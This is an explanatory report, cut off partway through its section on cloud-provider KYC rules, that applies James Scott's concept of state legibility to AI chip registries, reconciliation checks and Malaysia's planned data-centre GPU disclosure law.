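# Chip registries, cloud reporting and location verification: making computing power legible to governments

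## What did James Scott mean by legibility, and why do governments look for it in chips?

Companies train and run the most capable AI models on large numbers of specialised chips. Governments that want to oversee AI, or to keep its most powerful forms from a rival, therefore want to know who holds those chips. Three proposals for finding out have won support among officials and researchers. A chip registry would record who holds each advanced chip and where, and holders would update it at every transfer. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would require companies that rent out computing power to identify each customer and its owners before serving that customer, and to report some of what they learn. Location verification would check, by inspection, sworn statement or signal, that a chip is where its owner says it is.

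The most immediate purpose of all three is to stop diversion, the movement of a lawfully sold chip to a forbidden place or user. A wider purpose is to let officials know how much computing power exists, and who holds it, without asking the companies each time.

James C. Scott, a political scientist at Yale University, spent much of his career studying how states acquire this kind of knowledge. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he used "legibility" to mean how well a state can, from a distance, read, count and compare what it governs. His cases are land, forests, surnames, cities and farms. The book predates AI chips, so applying the idea to chip policy is this report's interpretation, except where a named author draws the connection.

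### Legibility and the records behind it

Scott restated the book's argument in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), using the example of a road between the Connecticut towns of Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road because it goes to Guilford, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Both names work well locally, but four other towns nearby have a Durham Road of their own, so an ambulance dispatcher who hears only that someone is bleeding on the Durham Road cannot know where to send help. On state maps the road is Route 77, a number that no other state road has. Residents learn less from the number than from the old name, but it lets a dispatcher who may never have seen the place identify the road.

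Like the dispatcher, officials in a large state nearly always govern people and places they do not know. Without their own records, they must rely on knowledgeable insiders. Scott calls these insiders local trackers, and they have their own interests. In eighteenth-century France, a measure called the pinte held 0.93 litres in Paris, 1.99 in Seine-en-Montagne and 3.33 in Précy-sous-Thil, so the same number of pintes in two reports could differ more than threefold in volume. The king's ministers relied on nobles and clergy to interpret such figures, and Scott remarks that these informants were quick to exploit their position. A government that wants to know where AI chips are today relies in a similar way on chipmakers, resellers and cloud companies, which keep the sales and customer records.

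Officials escape this dependence by making standard records, which Scott calls state simplifications. Maps, censuses, surnames and land registers are examples. He lists five features. Officials record only the aspects of life that interest them. They put them in writing, as words or numbers. The facts are usually static, describing the moment of the survey. Most are aggregates, such as a literacy rate or a count of farms. Finally, they are standardised, so that officials can compare every case on one scale.

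To make facts of this sort, officials fix a common unit, class and count each item in that unit, then add the items up. They may then know something that nobody knew before, such as how tuberculosis varies with income and neighbourhood. Scott stresses that none of this is simple-minded. A street map that showed every pothole and bush would be as unwieldy as the city and useless to a driver.

### Land, surnames and forests

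Scott's fullest example is land. He describes an invented but realistic village, based on his reading and fieldwork in Southeast Asia. Families have the use of plots during the main growing season, and the village redistributes the plots every seven years according to each family's size and number of able-bodied adults. After the harvest the fields become common land, where any family may glean, graze animals or plant a quick crop. A fruit tree belongs to the family that planted it, but fallen fruit belongs to whoever gathers it. If the tree comes down, the family keeps the trunk, the immediate neighbours get the branches, and poorer villagers get the leaves and twigs. Everyone in the village understands these rules, but a tax collector who asks who owns a field gets no usable answer, because nobody owns it in the sense he means.

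European lawmakers dealt with this by reducing the bundle of customary rights to freehold, under which each parcel has one legal owner who may use it, sell it or leave it to heirs. Surveyors measured the boundaries of every parcel and drew them to a fixed scale. For a Dutch land tax of 1807, all surveyors had to use the same units and a scale of 1:2,880, and inspectors checked their instruments. Clerks then numbered each plot on the map and entered the number in a register beside the name of the person who owed the tax.

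The resulting map, called a cadastral map, let an official assess land he had never seen. It showed the boundaries of each plot but not the customary rights to glean, graze or gather fallen fruit there. Courts recognised the register and not the custom, so people who held only customary rights could lose them. In India, a land settlement under British rule gave full ownership to those who paid the land tax, and Scott writes that millions of cultivators, tenants and labourers lost their customary access to the land. He also warns that the people who actually control a field may be quite different from those named in the land-office records.

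Permanent surnames made people legible to officials, roughly as numbered plots made land legible. Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had a given name and, where needed, a trade, place or father's name that their children usually didn't inherit. This was enough for neighbours, but Scott asks the reader to imagine a medieval English tax collector trying to identify men when nine in ten were called John, William, Thomas, Robert, Richard or Henry. Clerks added second names to the rolls, often without the bearer's knowledge. The names stuck as people found reasons to match their entries, such as inheriting a holding or avoiding paying the same tax twice.

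Surnames spread with the reach of officials. In 1427 Florence attempted a census of its subjects and their wealth, ages and land. One household in three in the city declared a second name, compared with one in five in the smaller towns and one in ten in the countryside. The census failed, partly because it was arduous and expensive and partly because, according to the Cato Unbound essay, Tuscans had little doubt about its purpose and stalled.

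In 1849 Narciso Clavería, the Spanish governor of the Philippines, tried to impose permanent surnames by decree, a change that had taken European states centuries. His administration compiled a catalogue of surnames and sent a few pages to each town, so whole towns got surnames that began with the same letter. He forbade priests and officials to accept any document without the new name. He forecast that the lists might cost as much as 20,000 pesos to draw up and would bring in 100,000 or 200,000 a year. He had also told clerks to write the old names beside the new ones, but they seldom did, and officials then found it exceptionally hard to trace property and tax payments from before the change. The surnames lasted, and by the twentieth century most Filipinos had one.

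Like the surveyors, the foresters of Prussia and Saxony began by simplifying a record. Between about 1765 and 1800 they worked out how to measure the wood in a forest. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent several assistants side by side through a sample plot, each with a box of nails in five colours for five sizes of tree. They marked every tree with a nail of the right colour, then subtracted the nails left over from the number they had started with to get the count of trees in each size class. Mathematicians used the volume of a cone to calculate the saleable timber in a standard tree of each class and checked the result against real trees. With tables of growth by size and age, a forester in his office could then estimate the yield of a whole forest.

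Then they changed the forest to fit the tables. They cleared the underbrush and planted a single species, often Norway spruce, all at once and in straight rows. The first crop, which might take eighty years to mature, was so profitable that foresters around the world copied the method. The second crop grew badly. Scott quotes an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 per cent after two or three generations of pure spruce. The first crop had grown well largely because of soil that the old mixed forest had built up, and the foresters had since removed the litter, dead wood, birds and insects that renewed it. They later put up nesting boxes and had schoolchildren tend ant colonies to make up for some of the loss. Peasants were harmed much earlier, because the plantations gave them none of the grazing, food and medicines they had taken from the mixed woods.

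The harm came from replanting the forest, not from counting its trees. This matters for chips because a registry appears only to count them. But measuring something can change it even when nobody plans it. French householders, for example, built with fewer openings once the state taxed doors and windows.

### Practical knowledge, high modernism and the four conditions

In the worst cases Scott describes, planners went wrong above all by ignoring mētis. The Greek word describes the cunning of Odysseus, and Scott uses it for practical local knowledge that is hard to write down. According to legend, European settlers in New England learned from their Native American neighbours to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. That rule gives a different date in each valley and each spring, while an almanac that gives 20 May for a whole region is too early for some fields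 and too late for others. Scott finds that factories also depend on unwritten skill. Workers can halt production without walking out by following every written instruction to the letter, because the job depends on habits and improvisations that are not in the rules.

Scott uses "high modernism" to mean strong confidence that experts can redesign society from a scientific plan. He distinguishes it from science, which proceeds by doubt, and treats it as a faith that borrowed science's prestige. His leading examples are the architect Le Corbusier and the revolutionary Lenin, so he does not tie the idea to one political side. He argues that a full disaster, such as Soviet collectivisation or the forced resettlement of Tanzanian villagers, requires four conditions together: the administrative simplification of nature and society, a high-modernist ideology, an authoritarian state willing to use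 force to carry it out, and a civil society too weak to resist. Chip records plainly involve simplification, but whether the other three conditions hold is open to argument.

Scott regards simplification in itself as an ordinary tool of government, as necessary to welfare as to tyranny. The US disease-control agency in Atlanta identified Legionnaires' disease and toxic shock syndrome because it gathered comparable facts from a network of sample hospitals. In May 1941 the statistics office of occupied Amsterdam used the city's excellent population records to map where Jewish residents lived, with one dot for every ten people, and the Nazi authorities eventually deported 65,000 of them. Scott notes that officials could in principle have used the same records to feed those people. The harm came from the Nazis' purpose, which the quality of the records made achievable.

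Scott also thinks officials sometimes learn what they want to know. The political theorist Jacob Levy (2010) pointed out that Scott's planners reshape society until they can know it, and that they learn much of what they need to administer it. Chip records can sensibly be judged the same way, by whether they give officials the information they need. No registry will describe everything that happens in a data centre, and it doesn't need to if its designers have said which decisions it is for.

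### Chips, clusters and cloud providers

People in this field usually call the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models "compute". During training, a model learns from large amounts of data, which takes more computation than any other step in building it. Deployment is the stage when people use the finished model. An AI chip is a data-centre processor, such as Nvidia's H100, built for the arithmetic of AI models. AI chips developed from graphics processors, or GPUs, which were first designed to draw images and which researchers began using for AI around 2010 to 2012.

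A single chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so developers connect thousands or tens of thousands of chips with fast links. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of compute that can be treated as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. In practice, most of the chips in a cluster are at the same site, because distance slows communication between them.

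Most users of such machines rent them from a cloud provider, a company that runs data centres and sells the use of its computers over a network. The large general providers also sell storage, databases and other services, while neoclouds mainly rent out AI chips. Renting complicates any record of chips, because the holder and the user are different parties and may be in different countries. A registry of holders would list the cloud provider, but only the provider could say who was using the chips at a given time. This is the reason for having KYC rules alongside a registry.

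The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the country's export controls, the rules under which a seller may need a licence to ship certain goods to certain countries or buyers. To write one rule for chips from several makers, BIS needs a common unit. It uses total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16 = 15,840, which people commonly round to 16,000. On 8-bit numbers it performs about twice as many operations, so the product is the same.

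TPP gives officials a standard unit for chips, somewhat as the litre did for volumes once measured in pintes. An official can compare a chip's TPP with a threshold without knowing how the chip works. Like every such unit, though, TPP covers only one of the quantities that matter. Sastry and colleagues name four measurable specifications of a chip: its speed, the bandwidth of its links to other chips, the size of its memory, and the bandwidth of that memory. TPP measures only speed, so two chips with equal TPP can perform very differently in a large cluster.

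### Why chips, and not data or algorithms

To make a model, developers need skilled people and three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. A government could in principle try to regulate any of these. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, argue that compute is the most practical one to regulate because of four properties.

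Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips, housed in a data centre that can be as large as several football fields, cost up to several billion dollars, and require permits and a large supply of power. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres with more than 100 megawatts of capacity existed in 2023. An operator could still put one underground or inside another industrial site. Even an analyst who finds the building on a satellite image does not know which models run there, or whether the machines are doing AI work at all. In Scott's terms, the building is visible but not legible. To make it legible, officials need a record from the owner of how many chips of each type are inside, who holds them and who uses them.

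Compute is excludable, meaning its holder can keep other people from using it. Anyone who wants to run a calculation on an AI chip must possess the chip or rent time on it, and the possessor can unplug it as a last resort. While one customer is using a chip's full capacity, nobody else can use it. But once someone has published data or an algorithm, anyone can easily copy it. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed.

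Like an algorithm, a trained model is hard for governments to track, because a single copy takes relatively little compute to run and a thief who has the file can run it in secret. Sastry and colleagues therefore want governments to regulate development as well as use, at the points where the most chips are needed.

Compute is also quantifiable. Officials can count chips, read their specifications and calculate a cluster's computing power from the two. Talent has no good unit, and even the usual measures of scientists, such as citation counts, vary by field and favour older researchers. Sastry and colleagues distinguish the speed of the hardware, which TPP measures, from the total number of operations a developer uses to train a particular model. A chip registry could at most give an upper limit on that total, whereas a cloud provider's report on a customer might give the total itself.

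Last, a handful of firms control the supply. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and in 2020 it had about 90 per cent of the contract market for chips made with processes of 10 nanometres and below. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for the design of data-centre GPUs, according to sources up to 2023. New entrants face high barriers, and the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Records of nearly every advanced chip can therefore start with one of very few companies, which can report the first sale on behalf of all their customers. The market could change, however, and controls on computing power may give other countries a reason to build separate supply chains.

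Sastry and colleagues sum up the comparison in a set of ratings, which also covers the finished model:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

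The ratings are the authors' judgements and are not based on measurements. They support the claim that compute is easier to govern than the alternatives, but not that it is easy to govern. The paper's illustrative policies include an international chip registry and mandatory reports from cloud providers, and its authors say they differ widely over which of the policies would be desirable at all. The paper recommends leaving small-scale computing alone, but concedes that a specialised model built with little compute might still be dangerous.

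They hope to gain what they call visibility, the ability to understand who develops and uses AI and how. They credit Elinor Ostrom's work on managing common resources for this emphasis. Visibility is a wider idea than Scott's legibility. A complete list of chips would give an official a great deal of legibility, but the official might still understand little about the models.

### Grain and tubers

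Scott came closest to the argument about chips in *Against the Grain* (2017), a later book on the first states. He asked why early states grew up around wheat, barley, rice, millet and maize, and why history records none that lived on cassava or yams. His answer is that grain is easier to tax. Cereals grow above ground and ripen at about the same time, so a collector can judge the crop by eye and come when it is ready. Officials can measure out grain in any quantity, it keeps well in a granary, and it is worth enough for its weight to justify a cart or a boat. Cassava can also feed a village, but a farmer can leave it underground for a year or more and dig it up as the family needs it. A collector who wanted a share would have to dig as well, and would come away with a heavy load that soon spoiled.

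Grain closely resembles computing power on two of compute's four properties and loosely on the other two. Grain was visible and divisible, much as a data centre is detectable and a cluster quantifiable. Data and algorithms are more like tubers, easy to hide and hard to assess. TSMC's factories are a rough counterpart to the fertile floodplains that kept early farmers together. But tax collectors wanted the grain itself, to feed soldiers and labourers, whereas officials who track chips mostly want to know who has them and to deny them to some buyers. Storage also matters less for chips, which lose value as newer ones appear.

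Scott's rule about crops also has awkward cases. The Inca empire kept freeze-dried potatoes in state storehouses beside its maize. Processing made the tuber suitable for a state's use, so legibility depended on people's work as well as on the plant.

Chips are already standardized before any official takes an interest in them. The manufacturer makes them to one design, tests them to one specification and marks each with a serial number, for its own commercial reasons. Scott wrote that uniformity is the virtue of any mass-produced good because its makers intend it for no particular buyer. He also wrote that large firms simplify the world as readily as states do, except that firms must profit from it. While the surveyor had to force a village into his categories, a registrar of chips can copy most of the categories from the invoice.

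Scott notes that his comparison of forests with taxation fails because taxpayers, unlike trees, were political actors. They answered new demands with flight, concealment and sometimes revolt. Chips, like trees, cannot resist being counted, but their holders can sell, lease, misreport or ship them abroad. Scott began his research by asking why states have so often been at odds with people who move around, such as nomads and runaway serfs, and the same question applies to goods that move. Barley stayed in one field until the harvest, but an AI chip may go from the factory to a server builder, then to a distributor, a data-centre operator and a second-hand buyer. A registry entry stays accurate only as long as each of them reports the change.

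## How would a chip registry work?

Nobody appears to keep one record of all the world's AI chips, though each company that handles a chip has part of the information. Governments rarely see the companies' records, and outside researchers have to work out totals from what the companies publish.

### What outsiders can already count

The broadest public estimate of AI chip sales is in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI uses earnings reports, company statements, analysts' notes and press coverage to estimate how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold or delivered. It converts these counts into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. The total was more than 15 million when the database launched. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, these five designers account for the large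 majority of the world's AI computing power. The figures start only in 2022 for Nvidia and later for the others, but the missing years matter little because sales have grown so fast that the last two years of shipments make up most of the total.

A registry has to record the model of every chip, because models differ in computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the processors Google uses for AI, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. The number of chips was about 65 per cent higher than in the previous quarter, but their computing power had doubled. A count of chips alone would therefore mislead an official much as a count of pintes did.

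Sales figures give a world total but don't show where the chips are. Epoch AI used customs records and figures on domestic production to estimate that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China made itself. Customs records have no category for AI chips, so *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data site OEC, uses the code for processors and controllers in general as a stand-in for AI chips, and a code for miscellaneous data-processing machines as a stand-in for servers.

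Customs figures can also miss many of the chips that enter a country. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, gives the example of the United States, which uses about a quarter of the world's chips. Its declared imports are only 3 per cent of world chip imports, and its factories make roughly 10 per cent of the world's chips, so together they account for only about half of what it uses. Much of the rest probably enters inside finished products, which customs officers record as phones, cars or servers.

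*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, compiles a dataset of individual large machines to help policymakers compare their owners and countries. The dataset resembles a registry, but it includes only machines that somebody has announced or discovered. Epoch's cluster data covers 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total performance, according to *Epoch AI*, a second-hand trade news brief from Tech Jack Solutions. When staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) charted Epoch's data, they treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds and left China out of their chart of planned clusters for lack of information.

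Outsiders can estimate who owns chips better than where the chips are, because a few companies own so much. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Full reports from these five companies would cover most of a registry. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, and most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use.

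### Following one chip through the record

To find out how an H100 reached a place where it is forbidden, investigators need a record of that individual chip, which none of these estimates provides. Three groups have proposed a registry of such records, for different purposes. Sastry and colleagues suggested an international registry in 2024 to show how much compute each company or state has. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats a registry as one of the tools countries could use to check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. Scher and Thiergart both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risks from AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a registry as part of a system that could halt the training of very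 powerful models. It takes most of its mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart, so the similarity between the two designs is not independent support for either.

A registry needs a definition of the chips it covers. Scher and Thiergart borrow theirs from US export controls, which are based on a chip's total processing performance (TPP), its performance relative to its size, and whether the maker markets it for data centres. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that technical agencies and chip-producing countries set thresholds from standard tests such as MLPerf, which measure how fast a chip completes AI tasks. These tests reflect a chip's practical value better than TPP does, but somebody has to run them on each new model, whereas an official can calculate TPP from a data sheet.

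The manufacturer then gives each chip an identity. Chips already have serial numbers, but Scher and Thiergart do not consider basic ones secure against a determined adversary. They suggest a private key, which is a secret number stored inside the chip. When an inspector sends the chip a random message, the chip uses the key to produce a signature that no other chip could. Another option is a physically unclonable function, which identifies a chip by tiny accidental variations in its manufacture. H100s already contain a private key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand an attack by a capable state. They estimate that a strong identity system would take one to three years and the registry less than one, so a registry built that quickly would probably have to start with serial numbers. Sastry and colleagues consider it an open question how to add an identifier cheaply without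 damaging the chip.

The first entry records a chip's identity, maker and first owner. Fewer than twenty plants make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could monitor these first entries closely. A plant might still not declare part of its output. Sastry and colleagues call the untraced chips "ghost chips", after ghost guns, which are privately made and have no serial numbers. They think it would be very hard to build a secret plant near the state of the art, and that a known plant would be unlikely to under-report. To check, inspectors could fit instruments to the production line, or compare a plant's declared output with the materials it buys. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also compare the declarations with shipping documents and large buyers' purchase records.

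From then on, every sale needs an entry. In Scher and Thiergart's design, the registry must show the new owner and location. Al Ramiah and colleagues add the declared use and keep the full history of owners. They call this a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held an item at each moment, like the one police keep for evidence. Its main practical use is to assign liability. If inspectors find a chip where it should not be, they can ask the last holder who reported having it how it left. Owners must also report moving chips between their own sites, or the recorded location will be out of date.

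Chips also break, and the registry will keep listing a broken chip unless its operator reports the failure. But if operators could remove chips from the list on their word alone, a dishonest operator could report a working chip as scrapped and sell it. Recording a chip as scrapped should therefore require some evidence, such as the dead chip itself or a witness to its destruction. A repaired chip has to keep its old identity.

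If the rules applied to everyone, they would cover universities and small firms with a handful of chips each. Sastry and colleagues ask how far governments could exempt such holders, and suggest limiting the rules to certain chips or volumes where individual privacy is less at stake. They mention a US tax rule as a precedent for tracking transactions. It requires businesses to report cash receipts above $10,000, including related payments that together exceed that amount. A chip registry would need a similar clause, or a buyer could stay under the limit by ordering through ten companies. Scher and Thiergart worry that any exemption could be too generous. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a state hiding a large project might spread it over data centres with about 5,000 chips each. They conclude that a treaty might have to cover fairly small sites.

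Finally, an authority has to check the entries. Scher and Thiergart would send inspectors to each declared data centre to look for a random sample of the chips that the registry lists there. If an operator has secretly sold 1 per cent of its registered chips, the chance that all 300 chips in a random sample are present is about 0.99 to the power of 300, or 5 per cent. The inspector therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip missing, whether the site has 10,000 chips or 100,000. But this method tests only registered chips, so the inspector also has to count the chips in the building to find any that nobody registered.

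Al Ramiah and colleagues would have certified outside firms do the routine audits, and would use software to flag anomalies, such as a chip registered to one laboratory that starts sending reports from another region. They concede that the system could become merely symbolic without routine, credible checks.

### Who keeps the record, and whether data centres register too

The designs differ most over the institution in charge and over the treatment of buildings.

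| | Sastry and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Producers, sellers and resellers | Chip owners and data-centre operators | Chipmakers and factories, then later holders |
| Who keeps the record | International, but keeper left open | A central regulator | A new international body |
| Which chips | New cutting-edge chips meant for AI supercomputers | Chips that meet US export-control criteria | Chips above a threshold based on benchmarks |
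| Do data centres register? | Not in the chip registry | Yes, in a separate registry | No, but auditors visit sites with high-risk chips |

The international body that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would probably have no power over sovereign states. It would set standards, keep the database and publish warnings, and national authorities would act on them. Customs officers could seize undeclared chips, and suppliers could refuse firmware updates or design software to an owner who broke the rules. This would give the countries whose companies make those products much more power than others.

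Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips rather than data centres. Only a small share of the tens of thousands of data centres are likely to house AI chips, separate sites can increasingly work as one, and a secret data centre may be easy to hide among ordinary ones. They still want a data-centre registry as a supplement, including sites that have no AI chips now but could switch to them. They suggest registering sites that draw more than 1 megawatt, enough to power about 1,000 H100s. That threshold would cover thousands or tens of thousands of sites.

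US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of their large clusters. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the threshold as 10²⁰ operations per second, together with fast networking. At 16-bit speed that is about 100,000 H100s, a hundred times as many as Scher and Thiergart would allow. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari takes the order as evidence that governments can administer such a reporting requirement, but adds that nobody tested whether reports would stay accurate if some companies tried to deceive.

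Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of a chip registry as "high", meaning that there is no major technical obstacle, and estimate that governments could design and introduce one in under a year. They assume political will comparable to the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks, call their assumptions very optimistic, and say they have low confidence in most of their estimates. The rating is good evidence that the database is easy to build, but not that governments would agree to one.

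Millions of unregistered chips are already in use, and finding them all would be slow. A registry could start with new chips alone and still cover most computing power fairly soon. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued, chips sold before the registry opened would make up 1/2.5, or 40 per cent, of all the computing power sold by the end of its first year, and 16 per cent by the end of its second. The registry would then cover about 84 per cent. If growth slowed, reaching that share would take longer.

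### The reconciliation sum

With a complete record, the authority could compare the number of chips in the registry with the number that the factories made:

chips made − chips registered − chips scrapped = chips unaccounted for

Suppose, for illustration, that factories have made 4,000,000 H100s, and that holders have 3,880,000 on the registry and have reported 80,000 as scrapped. That leaves 4,000,000 − 3,880,000 − 80,000 = 40,000 chips unaccounted for, or 1 per cent. The percentage is small, but 40,000 H100s in one place would be a powerful machine. At the H100's peak speed of about 990 trillion operations a second, they could perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If a developer achieved a third of that, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take about nine days. Above that level, EU law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and puts extra duties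 on its developer. A run the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and the largest known to Epoch AI in a summary with figures to the end of 2025, would take about fourteen months.

The number of chips a registry misses matters more than the percentage, because a developer who wants to train a model in secret needs only enough for one cluster. If the error rate stays the same, that number grows with production, and 1 per cent of 20 million chips would be 200,000. An error rate of 1 per cent is not pessimistic, given that Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate was 660,000, or roughly 3 per cent of what the industry had sold.

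Some gaps have innocent causes, such as late registration. If factories make 4,000,000 chips in a year and register each one a week late, about 77,000 chips are missing from the registry at any time, almost twice the gap in the example. The registry should therefore require the first entry before a chip leaves the plant. Epoch AI estimated that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but were running only about 16 million, assuming that a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation. An official who compared sales with working machines would find a fifth of the chips missing, although many would be in warehouses or half-finished data centres. The registry therefore also needs separate entries for chips in storage and transit.

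Officials can learn more by calculating the sum separately for each model, so that a surplus of old chips doesn't mask a shortage of the newest ones. If seller and buyer both have to report a sale, the authority can match the two reports and see at which handover a chip disappeared. Nuclear inspectors keep a comparable balance for uranium and plutonium. But even a gap of zero shows only that the entries agree, since a holder may still list a chip it has already sold.

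### Partial registries in Europe and Malaysia

The European Union already makes data centres report to a central database, for reasons of energy policy. Its Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 applies to sites whose installed computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts. By Scher and Thiergart's conversion that is about 500 H100s, half of their own threshold. The first reports were due in September 2024, and operators now have to report every May. The reports include figures such as floor area, electricity use and water use, but not the number of AI chips. The directive exempts sites that serve only defence or civil protection, and the public can see only aggregate figures. Each member state has to get its own operators to comply. An inspector looking for AI chips could use the individual reports to find data centres, but not to do the reconciliation sum.

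Malaysia's plan comes closer to a chip registry. Its government is under pressure over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company accused of channelling Nvidia chips to Chinese users, some of them through a Malaysian subsidiary called Speedmatrix. Megaspeed says it takes its obligations under US export law extremely seriously. Malaysian officials had few records to judge the claims by. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, the country requires no licence to import AI chips, and data centres need not disclose who uses the chips. Since July 2025, exporters have needed a permit to send US-made AI chips out of the country. In mid-November 2026, the trade ministry was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported imported chips.

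On 12 November Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that the law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. According to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), companies that plan to build data centres would also have to name the operators and locations. Johari wants to ensure that chips under US restrictions are imported for domestic use and stay in the country. In The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), he says some companies had rented space in local data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. Using import disclosures and export permits, the ministry could subtract exports from imports to work out how many chips should still be in the country. To complete this national version of the reconciliation sum, it would have to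 count the chips on site.

It is unclear whether anyone will count the chips. According to the technology site Tom's Hardware, cited by The Vanguard USA, Johari had not said whether operators must disclose models and serial numbers or whether officials would inspect sites. Tom's Hardware also called it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of AI chips at a site from its power consumption alone. Electricity figures could still expose a large mismatch between chips imported and power used. If 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts, an operator who has imported that many but draws only 2 megawatts should have to explain the difference, though the chips may be waiting for installation.

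The plan became narrower within two weeks. In The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), dated 24 November, Johari says that operators will have to disclose only GPUs that are subject to US export controls. In effect, Washington will decide what Malaysia's registry contains, and the contents will change whenever BIS changes its list. The Digital Ministry expects to present the bill to parliament in 2027, if the government approves it. The registry would then have to cover many data centres that are already running. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) reports that 55 of the 117 data-centre projects Malaysia has approved were operating in November 2026.

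The trade ministry also said it did not yet have details of the operators' customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research quoted in the Jakarta Post, called this understandable because nobody had previously required operators to disclose the information and most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. He recommended a secure reporting channel so that officials could identify the affected sites without exposing commercial secrets. Some operators may not have the information themselves. In colocation, the operator provides the building, power and cooling, and a tenant installs its own machines. The operator could report how many chips its tenants had brought in and still not know who was using them.

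## What must cloud providers find out and report about their customers?

Even an accurate registry would list a rented chip under its owner's name rather than its user's. Suppose an operator in Johor, Malaysia, owns 1,000 H100s and rents them to a local bank in March and to a software company in Shenzhen in April. The chips stay in the same racks and keep the same owner, so the operator has no change to report. An inspector who visited in April and found all 1,000 chips would mark every entry correct.

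Chinese companies had a strong reason to rent, because they could not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent time on them abroad. Soon after BIS tightened its controls on chips for China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of the most advanced American chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In October 2023 BIS extended its licence requirement to chips shipped to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau, but it did not say whether a chip that a Chinese company only rented was "for" that company.

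The industry term for this kind of rental is infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The provider supplies the machines, and the customer installs and runs its own software on them.

### The American proposals of 2024

The US government first tried to identify customers through American cloud companies because it was concerned about hacking. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules on foreigners who use American cloud services for cyberattacks. Three years later, BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed rules that would have required American IaaS providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, a copy of the proposal archived in a database of AI laws, also has a section on foreign resellers, who buy computing power from a provider and sell it to customers the provider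 never meets.

By 2024 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had added AI to the plan. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that a provider would have had to report any transaction with a foreign person that it knew could result in training a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability of this. Providers would have had to judge what a model might be able to do, although they normally could not see it. Slack, Duffy and colleagues point out in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the proposal defined cloud products broadly enough to include services that merely deliver web pages or look up internet addresses.

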